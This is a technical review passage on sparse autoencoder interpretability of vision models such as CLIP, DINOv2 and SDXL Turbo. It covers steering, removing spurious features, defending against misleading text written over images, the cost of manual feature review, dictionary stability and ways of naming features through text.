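Features below the threshold may still be useful. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may work only in combination or represent something outside the vocabulary, while others may not affect CLIP's output. A strength of 150 on every patch may also produce activations unlike any that CLIP computes from a real image.

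The score doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" gets the same score as one that promotes "sand" and "beach" just as strongly. Judging whether the words make sense together still requires a person or another measure.

### Features against neurons

Joseph and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP's neurons. With a quarter of the units in layer 11, steering neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 550 for features. They conclude that features give much better control.

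However, the comparison involves very different numbers of directions. If the neurons are the 768 entries of the residual stream, a quarter of them is 192, compared with about 12,000 features. The features reach 11 times as many words with more than 60 times as many directions, so by this count a neuron reaches more words on average than a feature does.

Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that similar proportions of neurons and SAE features are steerable, and that the SAE's advantage comes from its larger number of directions. Having more directions is useful to someone who wants to steer towards a particular word, but it doesn't show that the SAE's directions are better than others. Showing that would require steering 12,000 random directions as a baseline.

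### Removing hair colour and backgrounds

They next tested whether suppressing features could correct mistakes that CLIP makes by relying on the wrong property. In CelebA, the task is to classify a celebrity's gender, and the misleading property is blond hair. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading property is the background of water or land onto which the dataset's creators pasted each bird.

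Joseph and colleagues compared each feature's average activation on images with and without the misleading property. If the difference exceeded a threshold, they removed the feature by setting it to zero. They chose the threshold on validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they allowed a drop of up to 4 percent in the other groups.

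The table shows the accuracy on the worst-performing group in the test set, in percent, for whichever layer and SAE did best.

| What they removed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Random features | 77.78 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.59 |
| Selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Selected features | 81.11 | 86.67 | 24.61 | 36.60 |

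The controls make this stronger evidence than the bird examples. Changing random features has almost no effect, so the gain depends on choosing the right ones. Removing neurons helps less than changing the chosen features.

The strict gains are small, though. All the worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 images. Going from 77.78 to 81.11 percent would then mean classifying six more images correctly. The SAE features also had more chances to do well, because the best result comes from several SAEs at each layer, while each layer has only one set of neurons. But the selected features improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA at nearly every layer, which would be unlikely if the gain were just luck.

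On Waterbirds, even the relaxed result of 36.60 percent is below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes. Removing the background features evidently leaves much of CLIP's reliance on the background intact.

### Misleading text written over images

Text written across a photograph can often make CLIP misclassify it. For example, if someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues selected features of the last layer that were more active on ImageNet photographs with added text than on the same photographs without it. They then added features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with any of these. This gave 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1 percent.

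They compared removing these features with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token to place before each class name. The table gives classification accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading text.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Removing SAE features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
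| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 points. On its own, the method beats Defense-Prefix on just one of the three sets, by 0.01, although the abstract claims state-of-the-art performance. The results from combining it with Defense-Prefix are better evidence for the method, particularly on the third set.

Nobody needed to examine the 495 features one by one. The result supports the label "written text" for the group as a whole, but some of the features could represent something else and have little effect on the result. Joseph and colleagues automatically measured the steerability of 12,000 features but discuss only a handful individually.

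### Multimodal models and image generators

Other studies have applied SAEs to a wider range of models. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, examined 491,520 DINOv2 features across all layers. They found 479 whose active classes almost exactly filled a category in the WordNet hierarchy, such as whales, compared with only 6 of the same number of random vectors. In LLaVA, a multimodal model, similar features became active for a picture of an object and for a text definition of it, though this was only a qualitative observation. They also steered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, through its text encoder. The steered images had a CLIP similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with the feature's label added, against 0.216 to the prompt alone. They don't give the similarity of the unsteered images to the longer prompt,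 so the extra word might account for some of the difference. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs with 5,120 features on each of four blocks in the part of SDXL Turbo that turns noise into an image. They then moved features between two images as they were being generated, such as one of a pig and one of a bunny. In eight of nine kinds of edit, using features matched the desired edit more closely, for a given amount of change, than using neurons or steering the activations directly. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture.

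## What manual review costs and where it misleads

Reviewing every feature in a dictionary by eye is possible in principle. A few groups have done part of this, and their experience gives a fair idea of how much work a full review would take and how far to trust the result.

### Explaining one feature by hand

A reviewer looks at a feature's top-activating images, ideally with the active patches marked, and proposes a description. The reviewer then looks for counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but don't activate the feature, or that activate the feature but don't fit the description.

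Counterexamples can considerably change a feature's description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describe an early-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid, and stays inactive when a corner is split across several patches. The top images all show well-aligned corners, so they alone would suggest "L-shaped corner". Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a DINOv2 feature that is active on barbers but not on their clients, so "barber shop" would be wrong even if every top image shows one.

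Many explanations omit this second step. *From Activation to Intervention* says it is still common practice to retrieve the images or regions with the highest activation.

### The arithmetic

Collecting human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) took an estimated 500 hours of work and cost about $4,800 in pay. The descriptions were used to train MILAN, a system that writes its own descriptions of neurons. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the most active regions highlighted. They had to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence. Three workers described each neuron, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. Each description took about 30 seconds, according to early trials, and paid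 $0.08.

At the same pace of 30 seconds per feature, one reader would need about 410 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, to review a dictionary of 49,152 features for one layer of one model. The table gives estimates for this dictionary size. Its last two rows allow five minutes per feature, which is a guess at how long a proper search for counterexamples would take.

| Scope | Time per feature | One reader | Two readers |
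|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 30 seconds | 410 hours | 820 hours |
| Twelve layers | 30 seconds | 4,900 hours | 9,800 hours |
| One layer | 5 minutes | 4,100 hours | 8,200 hours |
| Twelve layers | 5 minutes | 49,000 hours | 98,000 hours |

Filtering out features can make manual review much shorter. It would take one reader 26 hours to describe the 3,103 features that Choi and Lim kept. But filtering only helps if the dropped features don't matter.

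One reviewer is probably not enough, because people describe the same pictures differently. For one neuron, the three MILAN workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The second description is probably the most useful, since it covers the other two, but someone has to compare all three to see that. The team measured agreement between workers with BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences using a language model's vectors. The averages for the seven models ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. Agreement might be better on SAE features, because MILAN's workers were describing neurons, many of which are polysemantic.

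Kim and colleagues did the largest manual review of vision SAE features described here. They annotated 200 features per layer in CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on class labels, about 6,600 in total, and refined the descriptions by repeatedly checking each other's work. They also ran a blind comparison, which Fry's post lacked. Raters judged 640 visualisations per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which showed SAE features and which showed neurons. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer.

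The middle layers scored lower than the early and late ones. Features there often represented things like the narrow space between two objects, or a vanishing point, and took "substantial cognitive effort" to interpret. Thirty seconds is probably too short for many of these. Showing the most active patch and the class along with the top image made features much easier to interpret.

### Retraining changes the dictionary

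A set of labels describes the features of one particular SAE. If someone retrains the SAE, even on the same data with the same settings, many of the labels no longer match any feature.

Fel and colleagues measured how much changes. They trained the same SAE four times with different random seeds and compared the dictionaries. For directions $d_i$ in one dictionary of n features and $d'_j$ in another, their measure amounts to

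$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi,\, s} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

where π is a one-to-one pairing of the features and each $s_i$ is +1 or −1, so a direction may also match its reverse. The best pairing gives the score, and two identical dictionaries would score 1. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features. Convex NMF is an older way of factorising a matrix into parts.

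| Method | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 0.839 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.895 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 0.555 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.893 |

An average similarity of about 0.5 between matched features from two runs can arise in different ways. If half the pairs match perfectly and the rest are at right angles, half the labels carry over. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, every label needs checking. Fel and colleagues read the score as meaning, to a first approximation, that half the features survive a rerun and the other half are new, but the truth is probably a mixture of the two cases. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its best match in another.

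Language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the features appeared under different seeds. They also found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, as in the table. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a definitive list of the features a model uses.

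Losing some of these features may matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one would reappear in an independent run. The stable features mattered most for reconstruction and prediction, while removing or adding unstable ones made little difference. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. In the Kempner Institute's vision SAEs, the most important features agreed far better across seeds than the rest, which suggests a similar pattern for images.

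### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

The relaxed archetypal SAE, or RA-SAE, is Fel and colleagues' remedy. An ordinary SAE can point its directions anywhere, and different runs settle on different choices. RA-SAE builds each direction from real activations instead. Fel and colleagues first group the model's activations into 32,000 clusters and put the cluster centres in a matrix C. The dictionary is then

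$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of W is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Without Λ, every direction would be a weighted average of the cluster centres, and so would lie in the region between them (the convex hull). With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the dictionary could contain (0.5, 0.5) but not (−1, 2). Λ allows small departures from this region, up to a fixed limit. Training adjusts W and Λ but not the centres.

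RA-SAE raises stability from 0.542 to 0.927 with almost no loss in reconstruction, but some of that gain may come from how the runs are initialised. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ at zero, so runs that share cluster centres also start with the same dictionary. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres would show how much the constraint adds. RA-SAE's directions also have a stable rank (roughly the number of dimensions they spread over) of 5.9, against 141.6 for TopK. Having fewer dimensions makes close matches between runs more likely, whatever the directions represent.

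A stable dictionary could also be wrong in the same way every time, so Fel and colleagues tested whether features match known objects. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20. For each object, they looked for the single feature whose activation best predicted whether the object was present, using the best threshold. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 percent with RA-SAE and 81 percent with TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 80 percent of the time with 20 objects and 56 percent with 9, so TopK's figure is less impressive than it sounds. RA-SAE's 13-point lead is better evidence for the method than the stability score.

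Anyone with a fully labelled TopK dictionary needs to know how many labels will still apply after retraining. If half do, one reader will need another 205 hours per layer to relabel the rest after each retraining, plus time to find out which labels no longer apply.

### Changing the dictionary size splits and merges features

Researchers may also want to change the dictionary's size. Enlarging it tends to replace a general feature with several specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting, and shrinking it tends to merge them again.

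The sparsity penalty helps to explain why an SAE may represent terriers with a single feature instead of combining a general dog feature with a second one for terriers. Suppose every dog adds 1 to an activation along the direction (1, 0), and terriers add another 0.75 along (0, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction represents a terrier with two active features, at 1 and 0.75, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 1.75. If the SAE has room for a third feature with direction (0.8, 0.6), it can represent the same terrier with that feature alone, at 1.25, because 1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1, 0.75). The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the specific feature.

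If a larger dictionary learns a separate terrier feature, the original dog feature may stop activating on terriers. Its top images still show dogs of other breeds, so a reader would still label it "dog", although the correct label is now "dogs other than terriers". Researchers who work on language models call this feature absorption. It is hard to spot from top-activating images because they leave out the images where the feature is not active. Reviewers therefore can't simply reuse labels from a small dictionary in a larger one, even where a feature seems unchanged.

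Adding features to a dictionary doesn't reliably bring it closer to the directions a model uses. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching feature aligns with each class direction in the last layer of a classifier. For TopK SAEs on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the average alignment was 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 features. On a vision transformer, it rose from 0.13 to 0.29. At 30 seconds per feature, a reviewer would need about 270 hours to read the larger dictionary and about four to read the smaller one.

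### Why sampling and ranking help only in part

Reviewers can estimate how many features are interpretable by reading a random sample. If 140 of 200 sampled features are interpretable, the true share is probably between 63 and 76 percent. Fry's selection of favourites can't support this kind of estimate because it wasn't random.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare features. Suppose three of 49,152 features in a medical model respond to a hospital's watermark on its X-rays, which the model might be using to guess a diagnosis. A sample of 200 has about a 1.2 percent chance of containing any of them. Finding none in the sample doesn't rule out much either, because even if the dictionary had 730 such features, about one sample in twenty would contain none.

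Ranking features by statistics, as Lim and colleagues did, directs attention better than random sampling, but every ranking depends on the dataset used to compute it. A filter computed on photographs of flowers and pets could easily have discarded their hockey feature. A filter against rare, weak features discards meaningless features along with meaningful ones whose subject is almost absent from the data. The watermark feature could be either kind, depending on how many of the X-rays came from that hospital.

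### Where a feature is active and what activates it

The marked patches may also be the wrong part of the picture, and more reading time would not fix that. Han and colleagues propose a method for finding the right part, called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE).

A feature can be strongest on one image patch because of what is in another. In a made-up example, a patch of spilled pills starts with a signal of 1 and a patch of bare floor with 0. One attention step adds 1.5 times the pills' signal to the floor patch and 0.2 times that signal to the pills patch, so the floor now has 1.5 and the pills 1.2. A feature that responds to this signal is strongest on the floor, but it would be zero everywhere without the pills.

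CaFE traces a feature's activation at one token back through the SAE's encoder and the layers of the vision model to the patches of the input image. The version that worked best uses AttnLRP, which divides the activation at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, including those that arrived through attention. This gives every patch a score, and Han and colleagues call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

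They applied CaFE to the large version of CLIP's image encoder, with an SAE at every layer. In one image, a layer 22 feature they named "Despair" is most active on a patch of floor, but the map highlights spilled pills elsewhere. A reader following the marked patch would have looked at the floor, and masks like Choi and Lim's could have hidden the pills altogether.

### The patch-insertion test

To check the maps, Han and colleagues start with a blank image and add patches from the original one by one, most important first, recording how quickly the feature's activation returns. If a few patches restore most of it, those top-ranked patches are sufficient for the activation. They compare CaFE's ranking with the usual one, which orders patches by how active the feature is on them.

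Han and colleagues found that CaFE's order restored the activation faster at all three layers they show (9, 16 and 22). AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients, which are other ways of assigning scores to patches. Even features that are active in the right place showed a modest gain. The paper plots the recovery curves but doesn't report the area under them, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

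The CaFE paper also describes the reverse test, deleting the chosen patches from the original image. The activation dropped to zero immediately whichever method chose the patches, so the paper leaves these results out. According to the abstract, CaFE is better at both restoring and suppressing activations, but the paper gives a comparison only for restoring them.

The insertion test has its own weakness, because a few patches on a blank background look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), Kim, Han and Kwak describe the test more cautiously, as a proxy for whether the patches are sufficient, and report that their method "generally outperforms" activation ranking. They also renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, dropping the word "causal". That change seems right, since the scores estimate each patch's contribution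 and only the insertion test changes the input.

Even an accurate map may not show how to describe a feature. According to Han and colleagues, "Despair" is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A map that highlights both would look much the same if either were enough. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to insert the pills alone, the face alone, and then both. Activations of 0, 0 and 5 would mean that the feature needs the combination, while 3, 2 and 5 would mean that each part contributes separately.

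### How common misplaced features are

Han and colleagues reviewed the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the map. They found hardly any before layer 9, and all of those were active only at the class token, which has no position in the image. The number rose in later layers and peaked at about 14 of 100 at layer 22, close to the layer Fry used.

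If the marked patches mislead readers on 14 of 100 features, the true share could plausibly be about 9 to 22 percent. The first 100 features may also be atypical, because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, and in one common design, training puts the most general features first. They acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. If the true share were 14 percent, the patches would mislead readers on about 6,900 features in a dictionary of 49,152.

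The features that are hardest to explain by manual review tend to be the abstract ones, which are also the ones people most want explained. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, feature 14 at layer 22 is active in seemingly arbitrary places, and its most active patches have no obvious theme. The paper's maps for this feature highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim, Han and Kwak conclude that the feature represents "three".

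Making the maps for every feature would be slow. Each one needs a forward and a backward pass through the model for one feature on one image, and a person still has to look at the result and come up with a label, such as "three".

### What an automated method has to supply

An automated method needs to describe every feature, since neither sampling nor ranking will reliably find the rare ones. It also has to be cheap enough to rerun whenever the dictionary changes. Choi and Lim have more or less shown that this is feasible. At the price they paid for GPT-4o's labels, labeling a dictionary of 49,152 features would cost about $110 per layer. The descriptions that workers wrote for MILAN cost roughly 35 times as much each.

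Scoring each description is the harder requirement, but it is necessary because no one will check 49,152 descriptions by eye. A model given the same images as a person, those that activate a feature most strongly, can make the same mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues found that such explanations often name the animal in the foreground when the feature responds to the background. A useful score therefore needs evidence beyond the images used to write the description, including images that should not activate the feature.

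## Rao et al. (2024) and later work: naming features through text

With CLIP, researchers can name features without looking at pictures. Its two encoders place images and text in a shared space, so researchers can compare a feature's direction in that space with the vector for each word in a list and name the feature after the nearest word. For 49,152 features and 15,000 words, the comparison takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, which a single GPU can do in seconds.

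### Discover-then-Name

The method comes from *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) and has three steps:

1. Train an SAE with an L1 penalty to reconstruct CLIP's image features.
2. Run a large list of texts through CLIP's text encoder, and give each feature the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder direction.
3. For each new dataset, train a linear classifier on the activations of the named features.

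If d_k is the direction of feature k, V the word list and T the text encoder, the second step is

$$\text{name}(k) = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; \cos\left(d_k, T(v)\right)$$

The third step produces a concept bottleneck model, in which every prediction passes through a layer of named features. In a made-up example, a photograph activates "beak" at 2 and "blue" at 1, and the classifier's weights for "blue jay" are 0.4 and 0.9. The score is (2 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.9) = 1.7, so a reader can see how much each feature contributed. Rao and colleagues find the features first and name them afterwards, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts a task needs, and the same features serve every dataset.

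However, the classifier doesn't test whether the names are correct, because it uses only the activations. Shuffling all the names wouldn't change its accuracy.

### Why did the same idea fail for Fry?

Fry compared his features with ImageNet's class names through CLIP's text encoder and got no useful labels. As far as he remembered, he also tried the decoder directions and a shift by the decoder's offset. He spent less than a day on it and didn't describe what the bad labels looked like. His attempt differs from Rao and colleagues' in several ways, so any explanation of why his failed is conjecture.

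The most likely cause is the SAE's position in the model. Rao and colleagues' feature directions are in the same space as the text vectors, but Fry's are in the residual stream after layer 22 of 24. Vectors there have 1,024 entries, while those in this CLIP model's shared space have 768. Fry described his attempt as a sort of "logit lens", a technique that applies a model's final output step to earlier activations and skips the layers between. If the last two layers transform a feature's direction before it reaches the shared space, skipping them gives the wrong vector to compare with words.

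Joseph and colleagues' steering results fit this account, because some late-layer features pointed to a single word once CLIP's remaining layers had run. But most features weren't steerable, so Fry might still have been unable to name most of the features in his dictionary even if he had run the last layers properly.

The word list is another possible explanation. ImageNet has no class for France, taxidermy or rain, so even a perfect comparison would have misnamed those features. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fry also had features for border terriers and mushrooms, which are ImageNet classes. The result also depends on which features he checked, since those in the low-frequency cluster have nearly identical encoder vectors and would all get almost the same label.

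The SAE's offset is a weaker candidate. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, tested subtracting it from the word vectors before comparing them with the features. With the subtraction, the similarities averaged about 0.1, and the best were 0.15 to 0.2. Without it, correct matches scored above 0.42. But for more than 95 percent of the words, the best-matching feature was the same either way.

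The names that features get should be similarly robust. For a direction d, a word vector t and an offset b,

$$d \cdot (t - b) = d \cdot t - d \cdot b$$

and the last term is the same for every word. Subtracting the offset can therefore change the order of the words only through the lengths of their vectors. It can make a correct name look like a poor match, but it is unlikely to turn many correct names into wrong ones.

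One could separate the main candidates by training an SAE on the final embedding of Fry's CLIP model and naming the SAE's features twice, once with ImageNet's classes and once with a large word list.

### How many features get a convincing name

Choosing the nearest word in a list gives every feature a name, even when no word in the list fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore set conditions that a name must meet, and counted how many features in several kinds of SAE had names that met them.

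Their own design is a hierarchical, or Matryoshka, SAE. It applies TopK several times to the same scores, with k growing from 64 to all 6,144 features, and training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors. The strongest 64 features have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, which encourages them to represent broad concepts, and the weaker ones fill in detail. One version weights all values of k equally, and another gives more weight to the small ones. After training, the SAE drops TopK and uses only ReLU. In the second version, about 17 percent of the features, or roughly 1,050, are then active on an average ImageNet picture, which is far too many for a person to read even if every one had a name.

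They trained on the final embeddings of about three million captioned images from the internet. The word list contains the most frequent single words in another large set of captions. A name counts as valid under three conditions:

- Its cosine similarity to the feature exceeds 0.42.
- It is the best match for that feature, so each feature keeps only one word.
- Its similarity is more than twice that of the second-best word.

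The table shows the counts for SAEs with 6,144 features.

| SAE | First two conditions | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 77 | 8 |
| ReLU, strong penalty (λ = 0.03) | 874 | 97 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 1,021 | 216 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 873 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 168 | 134 |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 195 | 125 |
| Hierarchical, more weight on small k | 237 | 140 |

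The better hierarchical SAE has 140 features with a valid name, or 2.3 percent of its dictionary, and the best TopK SAE has 3.9 percent. The paper instead computes its percentages from a total of 37,445 neurons, which is six times the size of these dictionaries. With four times as many features, the hierarchical SAE's count of validly named features fell from 140 to 121.

These counts probably understate how many features have a clear meaning. The list contains many synonyms, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which make the third condition harder to meet. A good feature for blue could fail because "bleu" matches almost as well as "blue". Dropping the condition raises the count for TopK with k = 32 from 216 to 1,021, although some of the added names are presumably wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the vocabulary prevents firm conclusions.

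A high similarity doesn't guarantee the right level of generality either. "Mammal" can be close to both a cat feature and a dog feature, but it is too broad a name for either. No single word describes Fry's feature for animals eating other animals. A multimodal model can avoid this limit by writing a free-text explanation from a feature's top images.

Some of the valid names held up in further checks. The feature named "smile", with a cosine similarity of 0.59, had smiling people in its top images and smiles in its top captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited features to see how the predictions of a celebrity gender classifier changed. For their example face, raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female. These edits test how the features affect the classifier, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

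### Dictionaries that split into images and text

The Kempner Institute's study and several others found that many features in SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of both images and captions are active only on images or only on text, even though CLIP's training brings matching images and captions close together. In the extreme case, an image and a caption never share an active feature. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls this a modality-split dictionary.

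Sparsity can lead an SAE to learn separate features for an image and its caption. Suppose CLIP represents a photograph of a dog as (1, 0) and the caption "a dog" as (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the SAE has one direction for each, each input activates only one feature, but the two inputs share no features. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the photograph activates the first feature at 1, and the caption activates the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.6. The first feature now represents dogs in both, but the caption's L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.4, so ordinary training favours separate features.

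Kaushik and colleagues prove a general version. If all matching pairs have positive similarity and a split dictionary reconstructs them exactly, then a larger dictionary exists in which every pair shares at least one active feature, with at most one extra active feature per input. The proof adds one direction for each pair, so it isn't practical for millions of pairs. The result shows that the split does not follow from the linear representation hypothesis alone.

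Their remedy changes the training. The SAE receives an image and its caption together, and the loss gains a term that is smaller when both use the same features. If z and w are the two lists of feature activations, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{gs} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

When the image and the caption each activate one feature at strength 1, the term is √2 ≈ 1.41 if the feature is the same and 2 if the features differ. The full method also excludes the same random fifth of the features for both inputs before TopK selects the strongest, so that the active features for both come from the same remaining set.

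The table shows how many features were active on at least one held-out image, at least one caption, both or neither.

| Model | SAE | Image only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | TopK | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP | Group-sparse with masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP 2 | TopK | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP 2 | Group-sparse with masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |

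A feature counts as active on both images and text even if it is active on thousands of images and only one caption, so the standard is low. Classification is a harder test. Kaushik and colleagues compared the feature activations of each ImageNet photograph with those of the class names and chose the most similar class. They classified 30.3 percent of the photographs correctly with an ordinary TopK SAE and 37.3 percent with the new method. CLIP's original vectors reach 68.6 percent, so much of the agreement between images and text is still missing from the features.

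To see the effect on names, they trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. They listed the seven features whose directions contributed most to the answer "blonde" and named them with Rao and colleagues' method, choosing from 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases. The ordinary SAE's list included "cactus" and "polar bear", while the group-sparse SAE's included "blond girl" and "blonde woman". The second list is clearly better and also points to the known link between blonde hair and gender in this dataset, but it is only one list of seven names. Polar bears are pale, so some of the bad names may be the closest available words for a feature that represents a colour or texture in images and has no counterpart in captions.

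### Sparse CLIP: building the features into the model

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoid the split by not using a separate SAE. They train CLIP from scratch, but widen the final layer's output from 768 entries to 55,296 and apply ReLU so that no entry is negative. The training task is still to match images with captions.

Sparsity emerges without any penalty. An average input activates about 365 features (0.66 percent) in one of the two large models and about 260 (0.47 percent) in the other, called Sparse+, which differs only in a lower cap on the factor that multiplies CLIP's similarities during training. In smaller experiments, ReLU alone let sparsity develop gradually and gave higher accuracy than an L1 penalty or TopK, which made the output sparse from the start.

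The loss favors features shared between images and text. Because no entry is negative, a feature can raise the similarity of an image and a caption only if both activate it. A feature active only on images makes the image vectors longer, which lowers their cosine similarity with every caption and makes true pairs harder to distinguish. Qin and colleagues found that most features respond to both images and text, and that this was already true after 1 percent of training.

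The cost in accuracy is small for classification and larger for retrieval, as this table of percentages shows.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of six classification sets | Correct image found first for a caption | Correct caption found first for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, same training data | 78.0 | 75.1 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Sparse CLIP | 77.1 | 75.6 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Sparse CLIP, Sparse+ | 77.0 | 75.1 | 41.8 | 57.0 |

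Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, whereas the captions in the retrieval test often mention several subjects. The wider layer also makes the image encoder 14 percent larger, and the researchers do not establish how much of the accuracy comes from the extra parameters.

They name features without comparing directions, by running 98,619 English words through the text encoder and seeing which ones activate each feature most. They report that the top words and top images agree closely for most features, but they don't give the share of names that are correct. One feature has British banknotes, buildings and food among its top images, while its top words are mostly names of cities. They call it "British", but using the top word alone would have labelled it with a city. Another feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips, their fruit,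 so either name alone would be incomplete.

Names can also go out of date during training. Feature 40397 first responded to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

Sparse CLIP is little help for understanding an existing model. Its features belong to a newly trained network, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that insights from it do not transfer directly to ordinary CLIP models.

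### Borrowing the labels of a language model's SAE

All of these methods need a text encoder that shares a space with the images. DINOv2 has none, so its features can't be compared with word vectors. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead label DINOv2's activations using SAEs already trained on several language models. They reuse the short descriptions of these SAEs' features published on the website Neuronpedia.

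They build a vision-language model from a frozen vision encoder, a frozen language model and a projector, which is a learned linear map from image patches to vectors that the language model can process. Normally, training adjusts the projector only so that the language model gives good answers about images. They add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \left\| \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \right\|_2^2$$

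The first term measures errors in the generated text. In the second, e^l is the vector of an image patch at layer l of the language model, and M is the set of layers the term covers, here the first five. The second term is small when the language SAE, which was trained only on text, reconstructs the patch's vectors well. Training therefore pushes the projector to express images in features the SAE has already learned.

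Kravets and colleagues test this with three measures, including reconstruction error, which is the second term of the loss measured at each layer, and sparsity, which is the share of the SAE's features that a patch activates. With an ordinary projector, image patches in Gemma 2 had high error and activated too many features until the last layers, and in Llama 3.1 they never came to resemble text. With the added term, image patches resembled text from the first layer. On 500 sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the training photographs, the error was 6.49 for image patches and 6.92 for text, and the shares of active features were 0.42 and 0.48 percent.

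Training minimises the first of these measures directly, so low error is expected. The third measure, the matching rate, is more informative about the labels. For each image and layer, Kravets and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the image and the descriptions of its three most strongly activated features. The layer counts as a match if Gemini judges that at least one of the three describes something visible. For DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma 2 model, the added term roughly tripled the average rate. Kravets and colleagues report a rate of 0.63 on ordinary images and 0.58 on the sketches and paintings.

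A match requires only one correct label out of three, so the rate could be 0.63 even if only 21 percent of the individual labels fit. A vague label such as "outdoor scenes" would also match many pictures. Judging the same labels against randomly chosen images would show how many matches come from vagueness.

A match also doesn't show that the label belongs to the right part of the image. Kravets and colleagues took labels that named an object in the picture and checked whether the most active patch lay inside that object's bounding box. With the smaller Gemma 2, the patch was inside the box in 93 percent of cases for DINOv2 but only 20 percent for CLIP. CLIP's figure rose to 64 percent with the larger Gemma 2, so the result depends partly on the language model.

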